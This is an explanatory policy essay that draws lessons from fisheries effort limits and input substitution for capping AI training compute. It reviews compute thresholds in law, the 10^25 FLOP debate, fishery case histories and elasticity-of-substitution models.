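# Fishing effort limits and AI compute limits: what input substitution in fisheries suggests about capping computing power

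## Limits on fishing, limits on computing power, and the comparison between them

To prevent overfishing, fisheries managers can limit what fishers use, such as boats and days at sea, or how much they catch. Many governments began by limiting boats and days. Fleets often responded by using bigger engines and better nets and by fishing harder on the days they had left, and some governments later moved to catch limits.

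Policymakers now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. Developers need very large amounts of computing power, or compute, to build the most capable models, and regulators can measure compute more easily than danger. Lawmakers in the European Union and California already use compute to identify models that deserve attention, and some researchers and legislators want to limit compute outright. Under such a limit, a developer who learned to build the same model with half the compute would be in much the same position as a skipper who learned to catch the same fish in half the days. The two cases may not match closely, but fisheries managers have decades of experience with this problem and AI regulators have almost none.

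### Why open access leads to overfishing

Anyone with a boat may join an open fishery. Suppose a boat costs $20,000 a year to run, and that when n boats fish the same bay, each lands fish worth 120 − 10n thousand dollars a year, because every extra boat leaves fewer fish for the rest. With five boats, each owner takes in $70,000 and keeps $50,000 after costs. Together they clear $250,000, a surplus that economists call the rent of the fishery.

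A sixth owner expects to earn $60,000 and keep $40,000 after costs, and so buys a boat. Each of the first five now takes in $10,000 less, a total loss of $50,000. The newcomer gains less than the others lose, but doesn't have to compensate them. A seventh and an eighth owner buy boats for the same reason. Entry stops at ten boats, when each earns exactly what it costs to run and the rent has disappeared. The ten boats together land fish worth $200,000 a year, compared with $350,000 when there were five.

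The main problem is that boat owners aren't charged for depleting the stock. A fish left in the water grows and may breed, but the owner who leaves it there has no claim on it, and another boat may take it. Pope, in *Input and Output Controls*, a chapter of a management guide from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes two end points for uncontrolled fishing: at best the fleet just breaks even, and at worst the stock can no longer reproduce itself and collapses. If gear gets cheaper or fish prices rise, the break-even point moves because more boats can cover their costs, and a stock that was safe a decade ago may no longer be.

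### Input controls, output controls and how fishers respond

An *input control*, or effort control, limits what people use to produce something. Bermuda's spiny lobster fishery has an unusually strict one. The government owns all the traps and leases out at most 300 a year, to at most 20 licence holders. An *output control* limits what people produce, such as a rule that an angler may keep at most five fish a day.

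Coverage matters with either kind of rule. Pope recounts that several countries once limited only their larger vessels because small boats took a small share of the catch. The small-boat fleet then grew without restraint, and modern equipment made it very good at killing fish.

The main weakness of input controls shows up in the simplest equation of fisheries science:

catch = q × E × B

Here B is the size of the stock, E is *nominal effort*, the number of units that managers count, such as days at sea, and q is the fraction of the stock that one unit removes. Multiplying q by E gives *effective effort*, the actual pressure the fleet puts on the stock. If a fleet fishes 1,000 days and each day removes 0.02% of the stock, the fleet takes about a fifth of the fish. If managers cut the days to 800 and skippers find ways to remove 0.025% a day, nominal effort falls by 20% but the fleet still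 takes about a fifth of the fish.

An owner with a fixed number of days can raise q by buying a stronger engine and towing a larger net. Fisheries economists call this *capital stuffing*, which means using more of the unrestricted inputs with each unit of the restricted one. Pope considers this tendency "always present" in input controls meant to make fleets more profitable, since the profits pay for the new equipment. Owners of gill-net boats can raise q even more cheaply by leaving their nets in the water while the boat sits in port, which uses up no days.

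*Effort creep* is the broader term for any rise over time in what one unit of nominal effort can take from a given stock. A skipper who buys a better fish finder contributes to it, and might have bought one even without a limit. Effort creep includes ordinary technical progress as well as capital stuffing, which is a reaction to the limit. Both weaken a limit on days, but only capital stuffing shows how people behave *because* of a limit. Pope cites a common guess that fleet efficiency grows about 2% a year, and adds that the true figure may well be higher where scarce licences make efficient boats more valuable.

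Managers who turn to output controls usually start with a *total allowable catch*, a yearly limit on what the whole fishery may land from a stock, such as 10,000 tonnes from a stock of 50,000. They no longer have to track engines and nets, but they now need to know how many fish there are. If they set the limit at half their estimate of the stock, and that estimate is twice the actual size, the fleet may legally catch every fish. A shared limit also starts a *race to fish*, since each boat tries to catch as much as it can before the fleet reaches the limit and the season closes.

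An *individual transferable quota* gives one fisher or firm a tradable share of the total catch limit, which removes much of the reason to race. The holder of 1% of a 10,000-tonne limit may land 100 tonnes whenever it suits, or sell the right. If managers cut the total to 8,000 tonnes, the same share allows 80. New Zealand and Iceland are the best-known users. Ireland and Namibia chose quotas that holders cannot trade, to spread employment more widely. Individual quotas lead to their own kinds of evasion. A holder limited to 100 tonnes may land the most valuable fish and throw back the rest, usually dead. Holders are also more tempted to misreport as managers divide the total more finely.

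### Compute, and what developers get from it

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication. For the most common model design, a rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the figure of 10²⁵ that recurs in the legal debate.

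Running the finished model also takes compute, about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The model in this example would have to process about 45 trillion tokens before running it had used as much compute as training it. Developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each question. The extra compute is used at run time, so a rule that counts only training compute does not limit it.

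*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a developer reaches a test score with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year, and a better training method or cleaner data lets it reach the same score with half as much next year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. AI researchers often multiply efficiency by physical compute and call the product effective compute. Effective compute has the same form as q × E in a fishery, because in both cases a regulator can count one factor while those being regulated keep improving the other.

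### Thresholds, caps and limits on chip sales

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A developer may exceed it, but must then test the model, report on it or let outsiders examine it. The fishing equivalent would be a rule requiring every boat over a certain length to carry an observer.

A *compute cap* prohibits the use of more than a set amount of computing power. If a regulator capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, a larger run would be illegal however carefully the developer tested the result. Caps can apply to one training run, to a company, or to one type of work. For example, a regulator might limit the compute a company uses for research on better AI but not the compute it uses to serve customers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) sees more promise in caps on specific types of work than does Dario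 Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

Limits on chip sales act earlier, by restricting who can obtain the hardware. They resemble a ban on selling engines to a rival's fleet, and governments use them mainly against other countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports as ways to restrain China, including one called Chip Security.

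These differences determine how far the fishing record applies to computing power. Limits on boats and days were caps, so fishers who wanted more fish had to work around them, whereas a developer that reaches a compute threshold can comply with the duties it triggers. Developers have some incentive to stay just under the threshold, but its strength depends on how burdensome the duties are, and a developer that expects to build a valuable model will often accept a few months of testing and paperwork.

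### The thresholds in law

The compute rules in the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53 are thresholds. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

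California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties, including a published safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which also had a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, and now wants binding rules that go further.

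*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends these thresholds as imperfect but among the best tools available for finding potentially high-risk models. On this view, regulators use compute to decide which models need a closer look, then judge the danger by other means.

Congress has begun to consider a stronger measure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let a federal body hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. The regulator could therefore choose between an output control, on capability growth, and an input control.

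### The dispute over 10²⁵

The compute threshold became a point of contention in Washington in late 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a framework for federal legislation that would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test for catastrophic risks in four areas, such as biological weapons and loss of control, publish the results and bring in an outside evaluator.

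By October a bill was circulating on Capitol Hill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* cited a Politico report in which an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the June framework. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, quickly objected. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10²⁵ FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

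Sacks raised the point again on November 30, after Amodei's new call for legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Sacks argued that compliance costs would hurt smaller firms and independent developers most, which would favour the large laboratories.

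The gap between the cutoff and the frontier is real. The argument about small firms is weaker, at least against the framework as Anthropic wrote it, because a start-up that trains at 10²⁵ FLOP would still fall outside the rules unless it passed one of two financial tests, which EconoTimes omits. The word "eventually" is better justified, because more companies will pass 10²⁵ FLOP as computing gets cheaper, and only the financial tests will then separate large developers from small ones.

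Anthropic acknowledges the opposite problem. The compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so that a fixed threshold begins to miss such models, and the company suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on capability. The two complaints can both be true, because the largest training runs keep growing, which leaves 10²⁵ FLOP further behind the frontier every year, while better algorithms make a model trained with that much compute more capable. If lawmakers raised the threshold to keep pace with the frontier, they would stop scrutinizing models at least as capable as the ones that first worried them. Pope's account of small boats is also relevant to the money tests, because if small developers can build dangerous models cheaply, a rule that exempts them leaves the same kind of gap that allowed the small-boat fleets to grow.

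### Fish and models side by side

Fishing limits and computing limits have been compared before. In *ICT within limits compared with fisheries within limits*, Ridoux proposes European fisheries policy as a model for reducing the environmental footprint of computing. Greenhouse gas emissions take the place of the catch, and the mass and electrical power of equipment take the place of fleet capacity. Ridoux also points out that Europe started with catch limits, found them insufficient and added controls on effort and capacity, so experience does not always lead regulators to replace input controls with output controls. However, Ridoux is concerned with pollution from computing. A comparison about the dangers of capable models has to join the separate literatures on fisheries management and AI governance.

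| In a fishery | In AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Boats and days at sea | Compute | Days differ with weather and season; one operation is much like another |
| Gear, engine power and skill | Algorithms, data and researchers' skill | An engine drives one boat; a published algorithm helps every developer |
| Catch | Capability | Inspectors can weigh fish; tests of a model can miss what it is able to do |
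| Depletion of the stock | Risk of serious harm | Depletion hurts fishers themselves; AI harms may fall mostly on outsiders |

The last row needs the most care. Each boat on the bay leaves fewer fish for the others, whereas a developer who trains a capable model doesn't use up a shared supply of capability and may even make the next developer's work easier. The two cases are still alike in that nobody charges a boat for the fish it takes from others, or a developer for adding to a risk that everyone bears. But overfishing crudely limits itself, because catches shrink, earnings fall, and boats stop arriving. Rising AI risk need not reduce anyone's earnings until something goes wrong, so developers would get no comparable signal to slow down.

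With those cautions, the argument from fisheries to AI runs as follows.

1. A limit on one input holds back output only to the extent that producers cannot get more output from each unit of that input.
2. When governments limited boats or days, fishers had both the motive and the means to get more from each unit, and in many fisheries they did.
3. AI developers under a compute cap would have a similar motive, because they compete for customers and prestige, and similar means, in the form of better algorithms, better data and more compute at run time.
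4. A compute cap fixed in FLOP would therefore hold back capability less and less as time went on.
5. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, whatever amount of compute went into it.
6. A limit on capability would therefore sit closer to the danger than a limit on compute, provided that regulators can measure capability and developers cannot easily disguise it.

The comparison depends heavily on the means in the third premise. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*. A value near zero means the inputs hardly replace each other, and a value above one means they do so easily. If algorithms and data are poor replacements for compute, developers under a cap will want to work around it but will largely fail, and the fishing record will be a poor guide. It is also hard to tell developers' reactions to a cap from ordinary progress.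 AI developers were improving their algorithms long before anyone proposed a cap, and those improvements would weaken a cap set at a fixed number of FLOP even if no developer changed its plans in response.

The sixth premise has a large proviso. Fisheries managers usually count only the fish that boats land, so they miss the dead fish that crews throw overboard. A capability limit would also miss anything a model can do that its tests fail to bring out.

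Input controls can still reduce fishing when skippers compensate for them. If managers halve the days at sea and skippers raise their daily take by half, the fleet exerts three-quarters of its former pressure on the stock. Pope suggests that managers plan for this response by allocating fewer days over time. If a fleet becomes 2% more efficient each year, they would have to cut days by about 2% a year just to keep the pressure constant. A regulator who capped compute would have to make the same calculation with a different rate of efficiency gain.

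## Case histories of fleets whose boats or days were limited

In 1969 the Canadian government capped the number of boats that could fish commercially for salmon in British Columbia. According to *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy*, the salmon fishery was the first major fishery in the world to adopt such a cap as deliberate policy. Boat owners found a way around it within two years, and the government spent much of the next decade adding rules to close the loopholes.

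In 1889 Canadian officials limited the Fraser River to 500 fishing boats and gave 350 of the licences to canneries, in proportion to how much fish each could process. Cannery owners who wanted more boats therefore built more canning capacity. The number of canneries rose from 12 to 18 in three years. The government dropped the limit in 1892, and a year later more than 1,000 licences were outstanding.

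By the 1950s managers were protecting the salmon mainly by closing areas and restricting fishing days, so that enough fish got past the nets to spawn. The fleet kept getting better at catching fish in the time it had, so managers cut the average fishing week from five and a half days to three and a half in the eight years to 1959. They kept using closures after 1969, so the cap on boats was never the salmon's only protection.

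### The salmon programme, rule by rule

Jack Davis, an economist who became fisheries minister in 1968, wanted to raise fishers' incomes and make the salmon easier to manage. He began by freezing the fleet. An owner whose boat had landed more than 10,000 pounds of salmon received a permanent licence, which stayed with the boat and passed to any boat that replaced it. Owners with smaller landings received licences that would eventually lapse. Under political pressure, Davis also let boats qualify on their catches of other fish, which added about 150 vessels. The fishermen's union had warned that licensing boats rather than people, and letting owners sell the licences, would draw too much money into the fleet.

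The first licences set no limit on the size of a replacement boat. In two years, owners retired 76 boats with a combined carrying capacity of 186 tons and replaced them with 76 boats that could carry 596 tons. The total value of the boats rose from $174,000 to $1,773,000. New boats usually cost more than old ones, so some of this tenfold rise would have happened without any limit, but age doesn't explain why the new boats could carry three times as much.

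Around 1970 the government ruled that a new boat could have no more tonnage than the one it replaced. But official tonnage was a poor measure of how much fish a boat could hold, because it included other interior space. A naval architect could enlarge the fish hold without changing the tonnage. Most salmon boats were also too small to need an official survey, which made the rule hard to apply to them. The government then limited length as well.

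The government also let owners merge two or more licences into one, a practice the industry called pyramiding, expecting this to shrink the fleet. An owner could buy out several gillnetters, small boats that hang a net for fish to swim into, and use their combined tonnage to license one seiner. A seiner surrounds a whole school of fish with its net and draws the bottom closed, so it can catch far more than the gillnetters it replaces. The government eventually banned pyramiding, and in 1977 it stopped licensing additional seiners, though some still got through. Owners could still install stronger engines, better electronics and powered equipment for hauling nets.

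The government also spent about $6 million between 1971 and 1974 buying some 360 vessels to retire them. According to *Commercial Fishing* (Read and Buck, 1997), a report for the US Congress, these vessels had accounted for just 3.9% of the previous year's catch, because the owners most willing to sell were those who caught the least. Meanwhile, buyers who expected the programme to succeed and raise profits bid up the price of a licence, which reached $4,000 to $5,000 per ton of boat by the end of 1973, and the government could no longer afford to continue. The economist Parzival Copes called this an "expectations trap".

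A regulator who capped training compute might go through a similar sequence. Developers could train smaller models and run them longer on each question, and if the regulator then limited run-time compute, they could spend more on data. We can't infer from the salmon fleet how well these substitutions would work.

### What happened to the boats, the money and the fish

| British Columbia salmon | At the start | Later |
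|---|---|---|
| Boats reporting salmon landings | 6,104 in 1969 | 4,707 in 1980 |
| Seiners, including those that also fished for other species | 369 in 1969 | 532 in 1980 |
| Fishing capacity of the fleet | Already excessive in 1969 | Two to three times as great by 1982 |
| Value of boats and licences, after inflation | 1969 level | Almost 500% higher by 1982 |

The last row overstates the growth in fishing power because it includes the resale value of the licences, which can rise without the boats being able to catch more fish. Salmon and herring prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, and owners would have bought better boats with or without a cap. *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy* says it is highly likely that capacity grew less than it would have without the programme.

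According to the same history, the cost of fishing rose but catches did not. We would expect this if closures were controlling the catch. Managers wanted a certain number of salmon to reach the spawning grounds. When a more powerful fleet threatened to take too many, they could shorten the season, which left the extra engines and nets idle for longer.

Salmon catches are a weak test of a limit on boats. Nelson and Turris (2004), in *The Evolution of Commercial Salmon Fisheries in British Columbia*, explain that the same number of spawning fish can produce very different numbers of offspring, depending on ocean conditions. In the late 1980s, about 10 to 15% of young coho salmon from the south of the province survived to return as adults. A decade later, 1% or less did. A change that large could hide the effect of almost any fishing rule.

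Dupont (1989), in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, used data on 245 boats from the 1982 season to estimate how each type of boat turned labour, fuel and gear into fish, and what the whole fleet would have earned if it had been organised differently. Salmon landings that year were worth $164.9 million, and Dupont estimates that the fleet fell $38.7 million short of covering its costs, including what the owners' money and the crews' time could have earned elsewhere. She estimates that with about 1,000 fewer of its 4,528 boats, the fleet could have taken the permitted catch and earned $14.1 million more than its costs.

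Dupont also compared the sources of waste and found that the largest was the wrong mix of boats. The government in effect reserved part of the catch for each type, which kept inefficient trollers (boats that fish with hooks and lines) in business when seiners could have caught the same fish more cheaply. Surplus boats were the second-largest source. Capital stuffing, which had received most attention from regulators and economists, caused less waste than either. That last result needs some care because tonnage limits had been in force for about a decade by 1982. Dupont measured the remaining waste in a single season and did not estimate how much fishing power the fleet had gained since 1969. Her estimates of the best tonnage for each type of boat were also too imprecise to rule out that the actual tonnages were already right.

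### Rising catches and wasted money

Economists usually count British Columbia's programme as a failure, and it did fail by its own aims, since Davis had promised fishers higher incomes. But people use "failure" for two different results. In some fisheries, the fleet kept taking too many fish despite the limit. In others, the catch stayed about where managers wanted it, but owners wasted money on bigger boats to compete for it. An economist has reason to object to both results, but someone who only wants to keep enough fish in the sea could accept the second.

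A compute cap would usually be meant to contain harm. If developers under a cap hired twice as many researchers, paid heavily for data and still could not build the models that worried the regulator, the cap would have been expensive but would have worked. The salmon programme is therefore weaker evidence against compute caps than it first appears. It shows that producers will go to great lengths to get around a limit on one input, but not that they caught more of the salmon the government was trying to protect, because a second set of rules constrained them.

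A simulation of Spain's Mediterranean fleet shows how an input control can waste money even when nobody buys a bigger engine. In *Fleet dynamics and overcapitalization under rational expectations*, Da-Rocha, Prellezo and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of reaching the same catch targets while depleted stocks recovered. One policy capped the hours of labour each boat could use, and the other let the most productive boats expand. The cap restricted only the most productive boats, since the others would not have used that many hours anyway. Owners of weaker boats who would otherwise have left the fishery stayed and waited for better times, and the fleet ended up about 14% larger than under the other policy.

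The catch in the simulation is the same either way, so the extra boats only add cost. A uniform compute cap on each AI company could similarly hold back the leaders and leave more room for weaker rivals. But the comparison with fishing may understate the danger. Several companies working just below a cap might be more dangerous than one or two, because each could make a serious mistake or have its models stolen.

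Excess fishing capacity can also lead to overfishing later. Between 1979 and 1984, Norway's government bought out 67 purse seiners, a quarter of the fleet, in a fishery where quotas and seasons already limited the catch. Read and Buck report that fishers afterwards put less pressure on the government to raise quotas above sustainable levels. Owners with large loans and idle boats have a strong reason to lobby for higher quotas. AI developers who had spent years improving their methods under a cap would have a similar reason to lobby for its removal, and would be ready to use those methods at full scale as soon as it ended.

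### Fleets that kept up the pressure on the stock

South Australia's rock lobster fishery is a clearer example of a limit that did not contain fishing effort. Licence holders there could use only a set number of pots, or baited traps, but the rules did not limit pot size. In 1987 the state began buying out licences, mainly to make the fishery more efficient, and within two years it had retired 41 of 238. The remaining licence holders increased their fishing so much that total effort fell only marginally. Their catches rose but so did their costs, partly because they had to repay the A$6.5 million the state had borrowed for the scheme. The government later introduced individual transferable quotas because it believed the buy-out had done little to control effort.

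Managers of northern Australia's prawn fishery tested a better measure of fishing power than the number of boats. They gave each boat units equal to the volume below its deck in cubic metres plus its engine power in kilowatts, and in 1986 set out to cut the fleet's total from 116,000 units to 70,000. As some owners sold out, the rest fished harder, and managers lowered the target to 50,000. Voluntary sales fell short of that target, so in 1993 managers took 30% of the units from every remaining boat. An owner who wanted to keep fishing with a boat of the same size had to buy units from someone who was leaving.

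The limit reduced the fleet from 302 boats to 137 in seven and a half years. But managers had to cut much deeper than they had planned, and Read and Buck conclude that the extra effort by the remaining boats, together with lower prawn prices, reduced the long-term benefits for both the stock and the industry. Like any such formula, the unit system also let owners substitute one input for another. A boat with 200 cubic metres and 300 kilowatts counts as 500 units, and so does one with 150 cubic metres and 350 kilowatts. If engine power adds more to the catch than hull space does, an owner can gain fishing power by giving up hull space for a bigger engine, without buying any units.

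Some of the skippers who left the northern fishery took up prawn fishing in Queensland, which annoyed people who already fished there. This shifted fishing pressure from the northern stock to other stocks. An AI developer could move more easily than a trawler, since it can rent computing power in another country without relocating its staff.

In New England, the main difficulty was that many fishing permits went largely unused. Managers closed the fishery for groundfish, such as cod and haddock, to new boats in 1994 and began to limit days at sea. They issued permits generously, and of the 1,663 boats that received one, only 412 earned most of their income from groundfish. The rest fished for these species occasionally or not at all. When the government tested a buy-back in 1995, it received 114 offers and bought 11 boats for $1.9 million. It then set aside another $25 million, enough for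 about 80 more. Those boats brought in 23% of the fishery's revenue but held only about 5% of the permits. If the cod recovered, owners of the idle permits could return and deplete the stock again.

The cod on Georges Bank were still overfished in 2010, when most of the fleet moved to shares of a catch limit. That counts against the limit on days as managers ran it, but it is poor evidence of capital stuffing, because managers may simply have allowed too many days. Pope describes how governments are tempted to avoid a fight by first licensing everyone, including people who rarely fish, and later have to buy back rights that have become valuable. A regulator who set each AI company's compute allowance well above its current use would create the same kind of unused reserve, and could cut the allowances several times before anyone had to use less.

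Britain's boat-length threshold is closer to the compute thresholds now in law. In 1985 the government began requiring special licences for boats longer than 10 metres that fished the most threatened stocks. Owners responded with new boats just under 10 metres, known as "rule beaters". In 1992 the government stopped issuing new licences for boats of any length. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold, would be equivalent to a 9.9-metre boat. The incentive to stay below the threshold was probably stronger in Britain, since longer boats could not fish those stocks without a licence.

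### Where limits on effort held up

Limits on boats, days or gear have also coincided with healthy stocks. American managers began to restrict permits and days at sea for Atlantic sea scallops in 1994. Late that year they closed large parts of Georges Bank, mainly to protect cod and other groundfish. Scallops don't travel far, so those inside the closed areas were safe from dredges and had time to grow. Managers later reopened areas in turn and limited each boat's number of trips and its catch per trip. By the mid-2000s both the stock and the yearly catch were several times their late-1990s levels.

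It is hard to say how much the limit on days contributed to the recovery, because the closures protected young scallops directly and the maximum weight per trip is an output control. Still, the fleet had a strong incentive to get more out of each day at sea, and any gains it made did not prevent the recovery.

The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, a group of island countries in the western Pacific, control some of the world's richest waters for skipjack tuna. Since 2007 they have limited the number of days that purse seiners may fish there, and they sell those days, mostly to foreign fleets. A boat longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days of its allowance for every day it fishes, so an owner gains less by sending a larger boat. The price of a day has risen many times over, and scientists still judge the skipjack stock healthy.

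The high price earns these governments a lot of money, but it also gives fleets more reason to raise the catch per day. Fleets can do this with floating devices that attract tuna, which the countries in the region ban for part of each year. Skipjack also breed quickly, so they withstand management mistakes better than most fish. The scheme shows that a limit on days can last many years in a valuable fishery, but it is weaker evidence that such a limit would protect a slow-growing stock.

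Western Australia had more success limiting lobster pots than South Australia, which turned to catch quotas because its limit on effort had failed. Western Australia's government froze the number of licences in the 1960s and controlled the number of pots. When the breeding stock fell worryingly low, managers cut the number of usable pots by 18% in the early 1990s, and the stock recovered. They cut fishing sharply again in the late 2000s, after unusually few young lobsters had settled on the coast for several years, and then moved to quotas. They had already shown that they could reduce the catch by limiting effort, and much of the case for quotas was economic, because a fisher with a guaranteed share can work fewer days and sell when prices are high.

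Florida went further than any of these and banned a type of gear. In 1995, after a referendum, the state prohibited gillnets in its coastal waters and limited other nets to 500 square feet. By 1997 mullet, which the ban was meant to help protect, appeared to be recovering. Fishers could not respond by using the banned gillnets more intensively, but some turned to other species, and Read and Buck warn that crabs in particular were now at risk of overfishing. By some accounts, as much as half the money paid to compensate net owners went to nets that people had altered to make them look more valuable.

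Fishers sometimes limit their own effort. Pope describes ports in Catalonia where the local fishers' organisation sets the hours boats may spend at sea, and a crew that comes back late loses time the next day. This works where a small group has a stretch of water more or less to itself, because its members benefit from their own restraint and can easily see who is cheating. The few companies at the frontier of AI could watch each other to some extent, but other developers are close behind, and restraint by the leaders would mostly give those developers a chance to catch up.

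### What the successes share

Managers of the scallop and tuna fisheries combined limits on days with closed areas, limits per trip or bans on certain equipment, so a skipper who found a way to catch more per day was soon limited by another rule. British Columbia also added rules, but they mostly covered the size and shape of boats, and owners could always improve some part that the rules did not mention. A closed area is harder to get around because a better engine doesn't let a boat fish there.

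Managers in the more successful fisheries could also tighten the limit when they needed to. Western Australia cut its pots by nearly a fifth without buying anyone out. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament passed a law in 1993 that allowed the government to restrict days at sea, but the fishing industry fought it in the courts and in Parliament, and the government never imposed the restrictions. Pope concludes that such limits are easier to introduce at the start of a fishery, when they require little sacrifice from fishers, than after the stock has collapsed. A compute cap set somewhat above the largest current training runs would follow that advice, provided that the regulator could later keep it in place.

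It also matters how well managers can see what fishers are doing. They can count lobster pots and follow large tuna boats by satellite, but Pope notes that satellite tracking shows only where a boat is, and that managers need additional sensors to confirm that it is fishing. Compute may be easier to monitor in one respect, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But a regulator who knows that a data centre is busy still has to find out whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

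### What case histories cannot show

A fishery in trouble attracts official inquiries, which produce the figures that later writers use, whereas a limit that works gives people little reason to investigate. Read and Buck, for example, say they left out programmes in Japan, Denmark and the Netherlands that were believed to have succeeded, because information about them was hard to obtain. Counting the successes and failures in such a survey would therefore understate how often limits on boats work.

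The failures may also look worse than they were, because governments often limit fishing only after a stock has begun to decline, as happened in New England. Such a stock may keep shrinking for years even under a good rule. A limit that seems to have failed may therefore have prevented a steeper decline, but nobody can observe the same fishery without the limit to check.

Successes are also hard to attribute. In 1991 a conservation group funded by anglers bought out every licence to fish for Atlantic salmon around the Faroe Islands, and early evidence suggested that enough salmon returned to European rivers to justify the cost. But salmon farming was expanding at the same time and lowering prices, which gave fishers elsewhere less reason to catch wild salmon. Read and Buck think the lower prices may have helped wild salmon more than the buyout did. To separate the two effects, researchers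 would need a similar group of salmon whose fishers faced the same low prices but kept their licences.

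## What economic theory predicts when one input is capped

Economists use models to compare a fishery with and without a limit, because nobody can observe the same fishery both ways. A simple model needs only two inputs, one that the regulator caps and one that producers may use freely. In that model, a cap may have almost no effect on output or may reduce it permanently, depending mainly on how easily producers can replace the capped input with the uncapped one.

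### A cap on one of two inputs

Suppose a fleet produces effective effort from boats and gear. Gear here means engines, nets and electronics. Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

Y = (½ × X^r + ½ × Z^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, X is the capped input (boats), Z is the free input (gear) and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula gives both inputs equal weight and assumes that σ stays the same however much of each the fleet uses. When σ is 1, the formula is replaced by √(X × Z), and when σ is 0, it is replaced by the smaller of X and Z.

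A fleet starts with one unit each of boats and gear, which gives an output of 1. The regulator then halves the number of boats, and owners double their gear. With an elasticity of 2, r is ½ and output is (½ × √0.5 + ½ × √2)², or 1.125, so the fleet fishes harder than it did before the cap. With an elasticity of 1, output is √(0.5 × 2), or 1, the same as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output falls to 0.8. With an elasticity of zero, extra gear is useless without a boat to carry it, and output falls to 0.5.

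Owners may go further than doubling their gear. The table gives output with half the boats and increasing amounts of gear.

| Elasticity | Gear at 2 | Gear at 10 | Gear at 100 | Unlimited gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 3.74 | 28.7 | Keeps rising |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.24 | 7.07 | Keeps rising |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.70 | 3.12 | Approaches 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.995 | Approaches 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

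If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling. The exponent r is then negative, so Z^r shrinks towards zero as owners add gear, leaving only the term for boats. The ceiling is X × 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). At an elasticity of 0.5, this is twice the number of boats, so halving the boats again, from 0.5 to 0.25, would lower the ceiling from 1 to 0.5.

But even an elasticity below 1 can leave room for output to grow a lot. At 0.8, the ceiling on output is sixteen times the capped input, so a fleet with half its boats could in principle reach eight times its old output. A regulator would therefore need to know both whether the elasticity is below 1 and how far below.

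Owners also have to pay for the extra gear. If a unit of gear costs as much as a unit of boats, producing the old output under the cap would cost about 9% more than before at an elasticity of 2, 25% more at 1, and 41% more at 0.8. At 0.6 it would cost more than twice as much, and at 0.5 no amount of extra gear could restore the old output. In the middle of this range, a cap can lead owners to spend heavily on gear and recover most of the output they lost. Whether they do depends on how much that output is worth to them.

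### When limits on inputs still pay

Campbell and Lindner (1989), in *The Production of Fishing Effort and the Economic Performance of Licence Limitation*, used this kind of reasoning to ask when a government should buy out boats or licences. They found that a buy-out comes close to the best policy in theory if owners cannot easily replace the restricted inputs, or if those inputs make up a large share of the cost of fishing.

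The capped input's share of costs matters because it measures how much output depends on that input. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and boats account for 20% of costs, a fleet that loses half its boats can restore its output with 19% more gear. If boats account for 80% of costs, it needs sixteen times as much gear. A limit on an input that makes up a small share of costs, such as the number of hulls, is therefore easy to offset by spending more on other inputs.

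Campbell and Lindner also found that buy-outs work better when the economic pressure to exploit the stock is not too great. Owners who expect only a modest profit from each extra fish won't spend much to get around a limit.

For AI, these conditions are mixed. Compute is one of the largest costs of building a leading model, which makes a compute cap more likely to work, although a cap on training runs alone would cover only part of a developer's compute. Developers are also under intense economic pressure, because they compete for very large markets and investors expect them to keep improving their models. Compute's high share of costs could still make a cap effective, but developers would have the money and the motive to look for ways around it.

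Regulators can also cap a second input. In *An agent–based bioeconomic model of a fishery with input controls*, Chapman and Cao simulated six competing operators over five years, using data on tiger prawns from northern Australia. When they shortened the fishing season from 37 weeks to 17, a cut of 54%, the operators fished only 26% fewer days and invested in more powerful boats. The total catch over the five years fell by less than 1%.

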